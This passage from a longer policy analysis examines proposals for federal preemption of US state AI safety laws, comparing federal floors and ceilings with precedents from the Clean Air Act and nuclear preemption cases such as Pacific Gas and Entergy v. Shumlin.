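States would keep their general powers to protect health and safety, including generally applicable laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control of zoning and of their own use of AI.

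Just Security objects that "undue burden" has no established meaning in preemption law. The phrase comes from interstate commerce cases, in which courts weigh a state law's burden on that commerce against the law's local benefits. The White House would have courts consider the burden on AI development and use, but does not mention benefits. A state law could therefore survive a constitutional challenge and still be preempted for slowing AI adoption.

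The rule about otherwise lawful activities raises a related problem, because AI can change an activity's effects. Setting prices is lawful, but competitors who feed their private data into the same pricing algorithm can coordinate prices faster and more widely than the drafters of antitrust law anticipated. Comforting someone is also lawful, but a chatbot that imitates a therapist can make its users dependent on it.

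The term "generally applicable" is no clearer. Courts use it in religious freedom cases, where they ask whether a law singles out religious conduct. Just Security gives the example of a state that requires employers to check automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. The duty to run the checks applies only to users of these tools, but it rests on a ban on discrimination that applies to everyone. The framework does not specify whether the duty or the ban determines if such a law is generally applicable.

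Supporters reply that existing law already covers much of the harm. The Cato Institute notes that attorneys general in states including New Jersey and California have said that their laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection apply to AI. In a separate statement for Cato, Frazier said the framework would let states keep enforcing the laws that protect children and communities. But in lawsuits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers have argued that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to users who treat it as a therapist. If courts accept these defenses and Congress also bars state laws written for AI, the states will have no effective way to respond to these harms.

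Congress could fix part of this by defining its terms, and Just Security concedes that nothing prevents Congress from creating a new standard. Developers also have reason to want definitions, because a vague federal statute could take years to interpret, and in the meantime they would not know which state laws they had to obey.

The boundary between developing a model and deploying it would be harder to define. Just Security asks how a court should classify a state law that requires companies to check training data for bias before releasing a model to consumers. The check concerns development, but it is meant to protect people after deployment. AI agents that adjust their own parameters while they work make the distinction even harder to draw.

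Just Security also criticizes the framework for putting so little in place of state law. The framework would impose duties on AI developers only in the area of child safety, and it does not propose safety evaluations of frontier models before release. Cato considers light federal regulation one of the framework's attractions. It distinguishes the framework from a longer draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee), the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions. Morgan Lewis, by contrast, treats Blackburn's draft as the clearest example of how Congress could turn the White House's ideas into a statute.

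### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered much more federal regulation in exchange for preemption in their June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 121 describes AI development as a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness" that needs uniform federal oversight, and it contains the three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" that development.

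The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. That includes setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their common-law remedies, and their laws on anything that happens "upon or after" deployment.

This avoids the term "undue burden" and gives courts a definition of development, but some ambiguity remains. For example, the mid-2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A court could plausibly classify such a law as regulating deployment, which the draft leaves to the states, because it restricts the release of models. The court could also plausibly classify it as regulating development, which the draft does not leave to the states, because developers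 would have to decide before release whether a model is safe enough.

The preemption would also have covered more companies than the federal safety rules. Those rules apply to frontier developers, meaning companies with over $50 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Section 121 protects the developer of any AI model, however small, and counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer. The draft could therefore displace a state law on how hospitals fine-tune diagnostic models, even where the federal safety rules did not apply.

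According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office named some of the laws the bill would preempt, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which deals with watermarks on AI-generated content. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the bill's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

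Some commentators thought the clause would affect only those three frontier laws, but the sponsors also included AB 2013, which requires training data summaries and is not a catastrophic-risk measure. Bullock also expected courts to read the clause more broadly. No existing federal statute uses "specifically regulating". He considers it narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law connected to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on spam email, which displaces a state law only if that law's text names the subject.

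Bullock therefore predicted that courts would look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses and was preempted. Otherwise, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from methods it disliked.

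On this reading, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt:

- a Texas law that, among other things, bars people from developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material;
- Colorado's SB 189, the milder law that replaced the state's AI Act of 2024;
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

He was less sure about child safety laws for chatbots, such as one in Idaho. The draft's exception for deployment would probably save some laws that affect training only indirectly.

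Supporters of wider federal control can cite the same list. Texas, Colorado and California regulate different aspects of development in different ways, so the patchwork of state laws that these supporters complain of has begun to appear outside frontier safety. But the draft would not have replaced most of these laws with federal rules on the same subjects. Bullock's main political objection is that it made no sense to ask supporters of child safety laws to give up laws they valued for a bill with good rules on frontier safety and none on child safety.

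He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. California, New York and Illinois meant their frontier laws as a starting point, and he expected states to pass stronger ones as the dangers became clearer between 2027 and 2029, when the draft would have barred them. The three-year limit partly addresses this concern, because Congress would have had to act again to continue the preemption. But the licensing and audit system for outside verifiers would have expired at the same time, putting pressure on Congress to renew both together.

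Bullock also found two weaknesses in the draft's federal rules. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported violations of federal law, although a developer could create a serious danger without breaking any law. It also didn't make clear whether a developer had to act after an auditor found its safeguards inadequate. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both problems. Bullock still wanted Congress to pass a similar bill, with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. He warned that without a statute, the executive branch would keep improvising, as it did in June with the export controls on Anthropic's model.

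Others rejected the bargain more firmly. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting the states would be a "generational mistake" because they had acted on technology while Congress stalled. On the right, Representative Chip Roy (R-Texas) also called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort but thought the audits too aggressive. The sponsors dropped the ban on state regulation of development before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July.

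### The Senate proposals

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune (R-South Dakota), Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

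The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so the scope of that override was unclear. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the preemption were equally narrow, the bill would resemble the FRONTIER Act. But Cruz had also written the Senate version of the moratorium, and he said a federal standard would need to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". That could mean much broader preemption.

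Cantwell, who was not part of these talks, published her own framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that it too has no legislative text. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology would write enforceable safety standards for frontier models. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. Government and outside experts would also keep testing models.

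None of the framework's six principles mentions preemption. One covers children, workers and human oversight of consequential AI decisions, subjects a split would leave to the states. Federal rules on those subjects could be a floor or a ceiling for state law. It is unclear from Cantwell's record which she would choose. The Washington Legal Foundation counts her among the supporters of a uniform federal standard, but she fought the moratorium and criticized the executive order's preemption as "overly broad".

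Two days later, Londoño replied that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it were a "unifying, preemptive statute". Cantwell could gain more influence over whether Congress passes such a statute. Roll Call noted before the November midterms that she might return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats took the Senate.

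## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

Congress could also regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier models through a federal floor, a national standard that every developer would have to meet and any state could exceed. Members of the House published two such proposals on November 19, 2026, one of them a revision of the FRONTIER Act.

### Why supporters want a floor

Supporters point out that the states acted first and that Congress has mostly borrowed from them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the June draft would "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to nationwide standards. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" because they are testing different approaches to frontier AI. A federal ceiling would end those tests soon after Congress had copied the first results.

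Congress also seldom updates technology statutes after passing them. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 still governs police access to email. Its text lets investigators obtain some messages more than 180 days old without a warrant, a rule written when few people left old email on a provider's server. An outdated federal standard does less damage if states may exceed it. The federal minimum wage last rose in 2009, but many states have raised their own since then.

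This matters more for AI because a ceiling would keep in place rules based on what legislators knew in 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would not let the federal regulator lower the computing threshold. If models below the threshold became dangerous, states could not impose their own transparency, audit or reporting rules for catastrophic risk on the companies that built them, and would have to wait for Congress to act. With a floor, a state legislature could cover those models in its next session. Congress could instead let the regulator lower the threshold, but that would help only if the regulator used the power.

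A floor would also keep state law in force if the federal rules started late, which was Khan's worry about preemption. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, warns that the federal rules "might not survive review" and calls displacing named state laws in those circumstances "a bold bet". With a floor, California could continue enforcing SB 53 while courts reviewed the federal rules.

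The clearest legal advantage of a floor is that it avoids some of the hardest classification questions. Suppose a state requires developers to have outsiders test whether their models can break into bank accounts. Under the July bill, a court might have to decide whether that requirement is a consumer law or a rule about catastrophic risk. With a floor, the law would stand either way, unless it conflicted with a federal requirement.

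### What the advocacy groups ask for

Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. His group thought the July bill was better but still opposed its preemption clause. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The LessWrong post explains more exactly that any member of the public, including an employee, could send the regulator a confidential incident report under the July bill, but nothing in the bill would stop an employer from firing an employee for doing so.

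The Center for American Progress, which opposed the 2025 moratorium, wants any federal AI law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan advocacy group, also opposes preemption and told the Washington Examiner in June that states should continue to lead. But in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026), the group's senior policy manager, worries most that a fight over preemption will prevent any federal law from passing. He wants Congress to judge a bill by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI, even if it leaves some questions of state authority open. He notes that more than 250 state lawmakers have opposed federal efforts to override their AI laws.

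Knapp rejects the warning about a patchwork of state laws, arguing that California, New York and Illinois are in effect setting one national standard. That is a fair description of the frontier-safety laws so far, but in making this argument Knapp partly concedes the other side's complaint that a few large states are making policy for everyone.

Some critics of the June draft accepted less than a federal minimum that states could exceed. According to Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed that draft because it would have barred states from adopting even light-touch transparency and evaluation rules. The group endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues the bill regulates. The July bill would still stop states from writing new transparency rules on catastrophic risk, so Public Knowledge seems to have accepted a federal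 limit on state rules as long as it was narrow.

### The two proposals of November 19

In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan announced a section-by-section summary of her updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow. The most important change is that the revision would let states keep standards stronger than the federal ones, whereas the July bill barred states from regulating three subjects. California, for example, could then enforce SB 53 wherever it requires more of a developer than federal law does.

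The revision also provides for an Office of AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, had criticized the July bill for giving nearly all its work to a new Under Secretary while saying almost nothing about the office that official would run. The July bill did not mention CAISI, the existing federal evaluator.

Obernolte did not join Trahan in announcing the revision, and he would have to give up one of his main arguments to accept it. In July, the sponsors' summary justified the bill's uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A federal floor would not ensure that uniformity, because states could add different requirements above it. For now, the revision is best read as Trahan's position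 rather than a deal between the two original sponsors.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released their outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on the same day. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency for frontier developers. Violators would face civil penalties. The government would also have "targeted emergency authority", subject to due process, to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

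Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but Jacobs explicitly said of the states, "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check developers' work and leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support gives the idea some Republican backing. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text, so the outline does not settle how a court would treat a state rule that differs from the federal one without clearly being stricter.

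### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the House floor, so Trahan will depend less on Obernolte's agreement than she did in July.

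She will still need Republican support outside the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who has pressed for broad preemption, can veto whatever Congress passes. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concludes that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need his signature. A floor could therefore pass the House but become a narrow ceiling again in negotiations with the Senate and the White House.

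Not all Democrats want a floor, either. When the July bill came out, cosponsor Scott Peters (D-California) praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Knapp wrote in August that preemption was a losing issue with voters, but the November elections did not clearly settle what voters think. Campaign groups that favor AI safety did well, although according to Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

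### The Clean Air Act and California's waiver

The Clean Air Act contains both a floor and a ceiling, and the ceiling has an exception. The floor applies to pollution from factories and power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on ozone, fine particles and other common pollutants in the air. Each state writes a plan for meeting the limits, and the EPA can impose a federal plan if the state's falls short. A state may set stricter emission limits than federal law requires, but not looser ones. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not reject a state's plan on the ground that following it would be too expensive or technically impossible for a company.

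A strict limit on a power plant mostly affects that plant and its customers. Cars are more like AI models, because a manufacturer sells the same product everywhere, and for new vehicles Congress chose a ceiling, from which only California can seek a waiver. The process has three steps:

1. California determines that its standards are, "in the aggregate, at least as protective of public health and welfare" as the federal ones.
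2. The EPA must grant the waiver unless that determination was arbitrary, California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards give manufacturers too little time to develop the technology.
3. Other states may then adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers at least two years' notice.

Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. More than a dozen states have adopted at least some of California's.

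The arrangement depends on federal permission, and in 2025 Congress withdrew some of it. It passed resolutions canceling three waivers, including one for a rule that would have required all new cars sold in California by 2035 to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids. The other two concerned heavy trucks. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent agency rule without a filibuster. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the waivers were not rules and that the act did not apply to them. The Senate voted to cancel them anyway, and Trump signed the resolutions on June 12.

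California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the act. Truck makers had promised California in 2023 to follow its standards whatever happened to the waivers, but the Justice Department now told them to stop. Four of them sued California in August, and in October a federal judge provisionally barred the state from enforcing the agreement.

A state that relied on an AI waiver would run the same risk. A floor written into the statute would be safer for the states, because no agency would have to approve their rules first. Congress could still repeal it, but would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate.

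### Would developers face conflicting duties?

The current laws differ mostly by adding duties, not by contradicting each other. If federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident and California gives it 15 days, a report within 72 hours meets both deadlines. A federal floor would still allow state rules to multiply, which Londoño and other supporters of preemption consider reason enough to reject it. Developers have to fill in more forms and deal with more agencies. Because the heavier state duties fall only on large companies, that burden is probably tolerable while three states are involved, but it would be harder to dismiss if twenty states each required their own audit.

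All three state laws already accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of some or all of their own requirements. Congress could encourage other states to do the same by designing one report and one audit that every state could use. But some states might refuse to accept them unless Congress made acceptance compulsory, which would take away some of the freedom that a federal floor is meant to protect.

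State rules could contradict federal law or each other. A state might require a developer to publish detailed results from testing whether its model can help make biological weapons, while federal law requires the developer to keep those results secret. Conflict preemption would then override the state rule. It would not resolve a contradiction between two states' rules if no federal law addressed the issue, so Congress would need to give someone the power to choose between them.

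### Which of two rules is stronger?

Trahan's revision keeps state standards if they are stronger, so someone may have to compare them with the federal ones. That comparison was difficult even for car exhaust, which engineers can measure in grams per mile. In the 1970s, California wanted tighter limits on nitrogen oxides, but the engine changes that reduced them made it harder to meet the federal limit on carbon monoxide. In 1977, Congress told the EPA to compare the two sets of standards as a whole, so California could be looser on one pollutant in order to be stricter on another.

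It can be hard to tell whether a state AI rule exceeds a federal minimum, because AI rules have no common unit of measurement. A state might require developers to give outside auditors direct access to a model's weights. The auditors could examine the model more thoroughly, but thieves would have another way to reach the weights. Or federal law might require a yearly audit that judges whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, while a state requires a quarterly audit that checks only whether the developer follows it. It isn't obvious which audit rule is stronger, and a developer that disliked the state's would have good reason to argue in court that it was weaker.

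Congress can avoid most of these disputes by making the duties cumulative. A developer would have to obey both the federal and the state rule, and nobody would need to decide which is stronger unless the developer could not obey both. Federal health privacy rules work roughly this way. They override a state privacy rule only if it is contrary to the federal one, and even then the state rule survives if it is "more stringent". The regulations define that term with examples, such as a state law that gives patients more access to their own records. If Trahan's text instead preserved only state rules that a court found stronger, it would bring back much of the litigation that a floor is supposed to prevent.

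### Could one state license models for the whole country?

California's car standards can apply only in the states that choose them because a manufacturer can build two versions of a car, which is seldom practical with a frontier model. If California required its approval before a model's release, a developer could withhold the model from Californians and release it everywhere else, but it would be giving up customers in the most populous state, where many of its own staff would probably work too. Even without such a power, California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026).

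The possibility is no longer remote, since Newsom's administration has recommended a state shutdown power. Supporters of a federal minimum can reply that a state would need this power only if federal officials failed to act, and that the Supreme Court accepted California's influence over pig farmers in other states. But a pork producer that stops selling in California can still sell elsewhere, while a company ordered to stop running a model in its California data centers might have to withdraw it from customers nationwide.

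Congress could meet this objection by combining a floor with a narrow ceiling. States could add to the federal rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports, but only the federal government could license a model or block its release. Courts could apply that boundary more easily than one based on catastrophic risk, because they could usually tell from a statute's text whether it allows officials to stop a model. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a state audit that a developer has to pass before release. The states would also lose the one power that could stop a dangerous model immediately, and would have to trust federal officials to use that power when needed.

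## Nuclear law: does the purpose of a state rule decide whether it stands?

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino compared the preemption of AI safety law to the Atomic Energy Act, which reserves radiation safety to the federal government and leaves economic matters to the states. But a state can often give an economic reason for a rule that also protects people from radiation, and courts have had to decide whether to believe that reason. They have used two main tests, a purpose test based on why the state passed the law and an effects test based on what the law does to the federally regulated activity.

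### The 1959 amendment

The original act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on producing and using nuclear fuel. In 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In 1959, Congress added a section on the states, now 42 U.S.C. 2021, and three of its provisions matter for preemption:

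- Subsection (b) lets the commission transfer control of some less dangerous materials to a state by agreement.
- Subsection (c) makes the commission keep control of other activities, including the construction and operation of reactors and the disposal of certain nuclear waste.
- Subsection (k) preserves the states' authority to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

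A state could therefore still limit how much hot water a nuclear plant released into a river. It was less clear whether the state could limit the radioactivity of that water, because the act does not declare that federal authority over radiation is exclusive.

In 1969, Minnesota's pollution agency gave Northern States Power a permit for a new plant at Monticello, with limits on radioactive releases much stricter than the AEC's. The state said openly that it was protecting public health. The company could have met both sets of limits, but it sued, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company by two votes to one. Chief Judge Matthes (1971), in *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota*, reasoned that subsection (k) would have been pointless if states could already regulate radiation hazards. He also worried that states might be "so overprotective" that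 they held back nuclear power, when Congress had told the AEC to balance safety against industrial progress.

The dissenting judge would have treated the AEC's limits as a federal floor. He argued that Congress knew how to make federal authority exclusive and had chosen not to. At hearings in 1959, a committee lawyer suggested stating the preemption outright and mentioned Minnesota's plans to license reactors as an example of the uncertainty. Robert Lowenstein, a lawyer for the AEC, replied that it was "practically impossible" to define where preemption would begin and end, and that the courts could settle the details. Representative Durham objected that a law should be clear enough to avoid litigation.

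The Supreme Court affirmed the Eighth Circuit's decision in April 1972 without a full opinion. Another court soon treated the affirmance as "conclusive" against state control of nuclear plants, in a ruling reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1972). After that, a state that wanted to restrict a nuclear plant had good reason to justify the restriction on grounds other than radiation.

### California's economic argument

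In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Legislators gave an economic reason, which was that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might run out of storage space and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for it.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban. Justice Byron White, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from the limited powers it had given to states. A ban based on safety would therefore have been invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed a new power plant and could afford it, and a federal license allows a company to build a plant but does not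 require it to.

White applied a lenient purpose test. He accepted the economic explanation in a legislative committee's report. The utilities pointed to a ballot initiative on the same subject that had been more openly about safety, but he gave it little weight because voters had rejected it. He called the search for legislators' motives often "an unsatisfactory venture", and "particularly pointless" in this case because California could have stopped new plants by refusing permits one at a time on economic grounds. Virginia quoted both phrases 35 years later in its *Supplemental Brief of Respondent* (2018) to defend its own nuclear law.

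White wrote that California could not regulate how companies built or operated nuclear plants, even for reasons unrelated to safety. It could only decide whether to allow new ones. Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens would have let a state ban new plants even out of fear of radiation, so that no court would have to examine the reason for a ban.

It is hard to know how much California's legislators cared about electricity bills and how much about radiation. Whatever their motive, the ban prevented accidents at new plants by preventing their construction. Other states also kept new plants out for a long time. New Jersey's de facto moratorium stalled construction for 50 years before the state lifted it in April 2026, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear New York and New Jersey* (2026).

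### Utah's rules on services, roads and liability

Utah used several state powers at once to keep out spent fuel, the highly radioactive fuel that reactors have finished with. In 1997, a group of utilities applied to the NRC to store up to 40,000 metric tons of it on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, with the band's agreement. Over the next few years, Utah passed laws that:

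- required the county to restrict the storage of spent fuel, and barred it from supplying the site with services such as policing and fire protection;
- required the operator to pay the state a sum covering most of the damage that an accident could cause beyond the funds already available;
- gave the governor and legislature control over new roads around the site.

Utah defended these as ordinary laws on local services, roads and the state's own financial risks. In *Skull Valley Band v. Nielson* (2004), the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck them down without a dissent. It considered both the purpose and the effect of the laws, and concluded that a state could not use its power over such matters to regulate radiation hazards. The court also rejected Utah's argument that it had to calculate exactly what the laws would cost the operator before it could find them preempted.

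The real purpose of Utah's laws was easier to see than that of California's ban. A state has good reasons to decide which roads to build and where to send its fire engines, but it has few reasons to forbid a county to put out fires at a project site other than opposition to the project. The NRC licensed the site in 2006, but the Interior Department then refused to approve the lease and the transport arrangements, and the utilities never built it.

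### Vermont's legislative record

Vermont tried to use California's argument against a plant that was already running. Under a 2006 law, the Vermont Yankee plant could not operate beyond March 2012 unless the legislature approved. A 2005 law also required the legislature's approval for storing spent fuel produced after that date. Vermont's stated reasons included its future need for power and the economic effects of long-term nuclear waste storage. In 2010, the state senate voted 26 to 4 against letting the plant continue. The NRC renewed the plant's license for 20 years in 2011, and Entergy, the plant's owner, sued the state.

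In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), a unanimous three-judge panel of the Second Circuit, which covers Vermont and New York, held that federal law preempted both requirements. The panel applied a purpose test, and the legislators' own words provided most of the evidence. Judge Kenneth Karas quotes some of them in a later case, *Holtec International et al v. The State Of New York*. One legislator said, "Okay, let's find another word for safety". Another said that "only the feds are allowed to think of safety issues" and that the legislators were careful not to use the word. The Second Circuit found that these remarks were part of a consistent effort to "obfuscate the record" with reasons that the legislators thought would satisfy *Pacific Gas*.

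The Second Circuit also refused to simply accept the purpose a legislature gives, reasoning that a state could then escape almost any federal law by publishing a committee report that named some other interest. California had won its case partly with a committee report, so the Second Circuit applied the purpose test more strictly than the Supreme Court had.

Less than two weeks after the ruling, Entergy announced that it would close the plant for financial reasons. It shut the reactor down at the end of 2014.

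### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

Virginia has banned uranium mining since the 1980s. It did not need to disguise the ban's purpose, because it was regulating an earlier stage of the process. Virginia Uranium, a company that wanted to mine a deposit at Coles Hill, argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the NRC the only regulator.

The act gives the NRC authority over uranium only after it has been removed from the ground. The NRC regulates milling, which separates uranium from the ore, and the storage of tailings, the radioactive waste left by milling. A state without uranium mines will have little of either, so a ban on mining also prevents most of what the NRC would have regulated there. The company alleged that this was Virginia's real purpose. Virginia had asked the courts to dismiss the suit at the start, so they had to assume the allegation was true and decide whether it mattered.

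In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three, but the six justices in the majority split evenly between two opinions.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, thought Virginia's motive irrelevant because Congress had left mining on private land to the states. In his view, field preemption generally depends on what a state did, not why. He accepted that the Court had looked at motive in *Pacific Gas*, but thought it did so only because California's law came close to a core federal power, the regulation of plant construction. He warned that if federal courts examined state motives more widely, they would discourage open debate in legislatures and encourage "secrecy and subterfuge", as quoted in Route Fifty's *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019).

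Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that a state may ban mining for any reason. But she thought Gorsuch had criticized the purpose test far more than the case required, and that the test was proper for activities the act does regulate. The federal government had argued that the ban was a pretext for regulating mills and tailings. Ginsburg replied that Virginia had regulated neither, and she distinguished *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which California's sales ban had in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. The Regulatory Review adds that, under her reasoning, any ore or tailings that entered Virginia would still be subject to federal law.

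Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito. He argued that a state may not use its power over mining to regulate the safety of milling, which is outside its control. Because the Court had to assume that this was Virginia's aim, he would have let the company's suit go ahead.

The law professor Emily Hammond concluded on SCOTUSblog that the Court had given no clear answer on the role of a state's purpose, though the outcome for mining is clear. Under the resulting division, as Hogan summarizes it in a law review note, states may regulate activities outside the act for any purpose, and activities inside it for any purpose except radiation safety. Rassenfoss (2021) treats the difference between upstream and downstream rules as one of the case's main principles. A state has much more freedom when it regulates a stage before federal authority begins than when it regulates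 a later one. Utah and Vermont both lost when they tried to control spent fuel, which the NRC regulates closely.

### New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson

Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, closed in 2021. Its owner, Holtec, is dismantling it and has more than a million gallons of water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is impractical to remove. While the plant was running, its operators regularly released such water into the Hudson River under their federal licenses. The estimated radiation dose from the plant's liquid releases was about a thousandth of the federal safety limit.

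In February 2023, state senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill against discharging radioactive material into any of New York's waters. In his supporting memo, he warned of health risks and noted that the Hudson supplies drinking water to more than 100,000 people, but he also mentioned property values. In May, he and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced identical bills in the two houses, covering only discharges into the Hudson from plants being dismantled. Their new memos dealt with property values and economic development. The law that Governor Hochul signed in August contains four legislative findings about economic harm and none that the water is unsafe.

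The sponsors kept to this in debate. Harckham acknowledged that health was a federal matter and said the bill was about "the economic impact that the communities fear this will have". He cited *Pacific Gas* and subsection (k) as his legal basis.

Holtec sued, and Karas ruled on September 24, 2025. He thought he had to consider the law's purpose because the law dealt with the disposal of licensed nuclear material, which subsection (c) reserves to the commission. He refused to use Harckham's first bill as evidence, just as White had set aside the failed California initiative. He also distinguished New York's law from Vermont's, whose legislators had hidden a safety concern behind other reasons. He thought New York's legislators were trying to "thread a needle" that they believed *Pacific Gas* had left for them. He called it "a close call" but found no improper primary purpose.

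New York still lost because Karas then applied an effects test from *English v. General Electric* (1990), a nuclear worker's suit over retaliation. Under this test, federal law preempts a state law that has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety levels made by people who build or operate nuclear facilities. The New York law ruled out a disposal method that federal regulators accept, so Holtec would have had to choose another, such as storing the water in tanks, letting it evaporate, or mixing it with clay and taking it away by truck or train.

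New York objected that Holtec had not shown that any of these methods was less safe. Karas answered that the test concerns effects on decisions about safety, so Holtec did not have to prove an effect on safety itself. This made the test much easier for Holtec to meet, and it meant that a state law could fail even if it left everyone's exposure to radiation almost unchanged.

The next day, Holtec told a public meeting that it was not looking to discharge water in the near term (Peekskill Herald, *Legislators officials residents react to talk of nuclear expansion at Indian Point*). New York appealed to the Second Circuit in October 2025 (Goldberg 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). In June 2026, Engineering News-Record reported that the court would hear arguments soon (*Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*). The same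 court decided the Vermont case, so it could also reconsider whether New York's purpose was as acceptable as Karas thought.

With each court decision, state legislatures learned more about what to say, and their records showed less evidence of a health purpose. Minnesota said in 1969 that it was regulating radiation to protect health, and it lost in court. Vermont's legislators knew they should avoid talking about radiation's health effects, but they discussed the need to avoid it. New York's sponsors replaced a bill that mentioned health with one that did not, and told their colleagues which Supreme Court case they were relying on. This does not prove that the sponsors were insincere, since people who live beside a river may well worry about house prices.

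### Payments and water permits

States have also used charges to discourage nuclear activities. Vermont made the owner of Vermont Yankee pay into a state clean energy fund as a condition of building dry storage, which keeps spent fuel in sealed containers instead of a pool. In 2012, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reasoned that such a payment could deter a company from building storage that federal law encourages. On that reasoning, a charge can affect safety decisions even if the state spends the money on something unrelated. Courts have not said how large a charge must be before federal law overrides it, and an operator could argue that almost any fee affects its choices.

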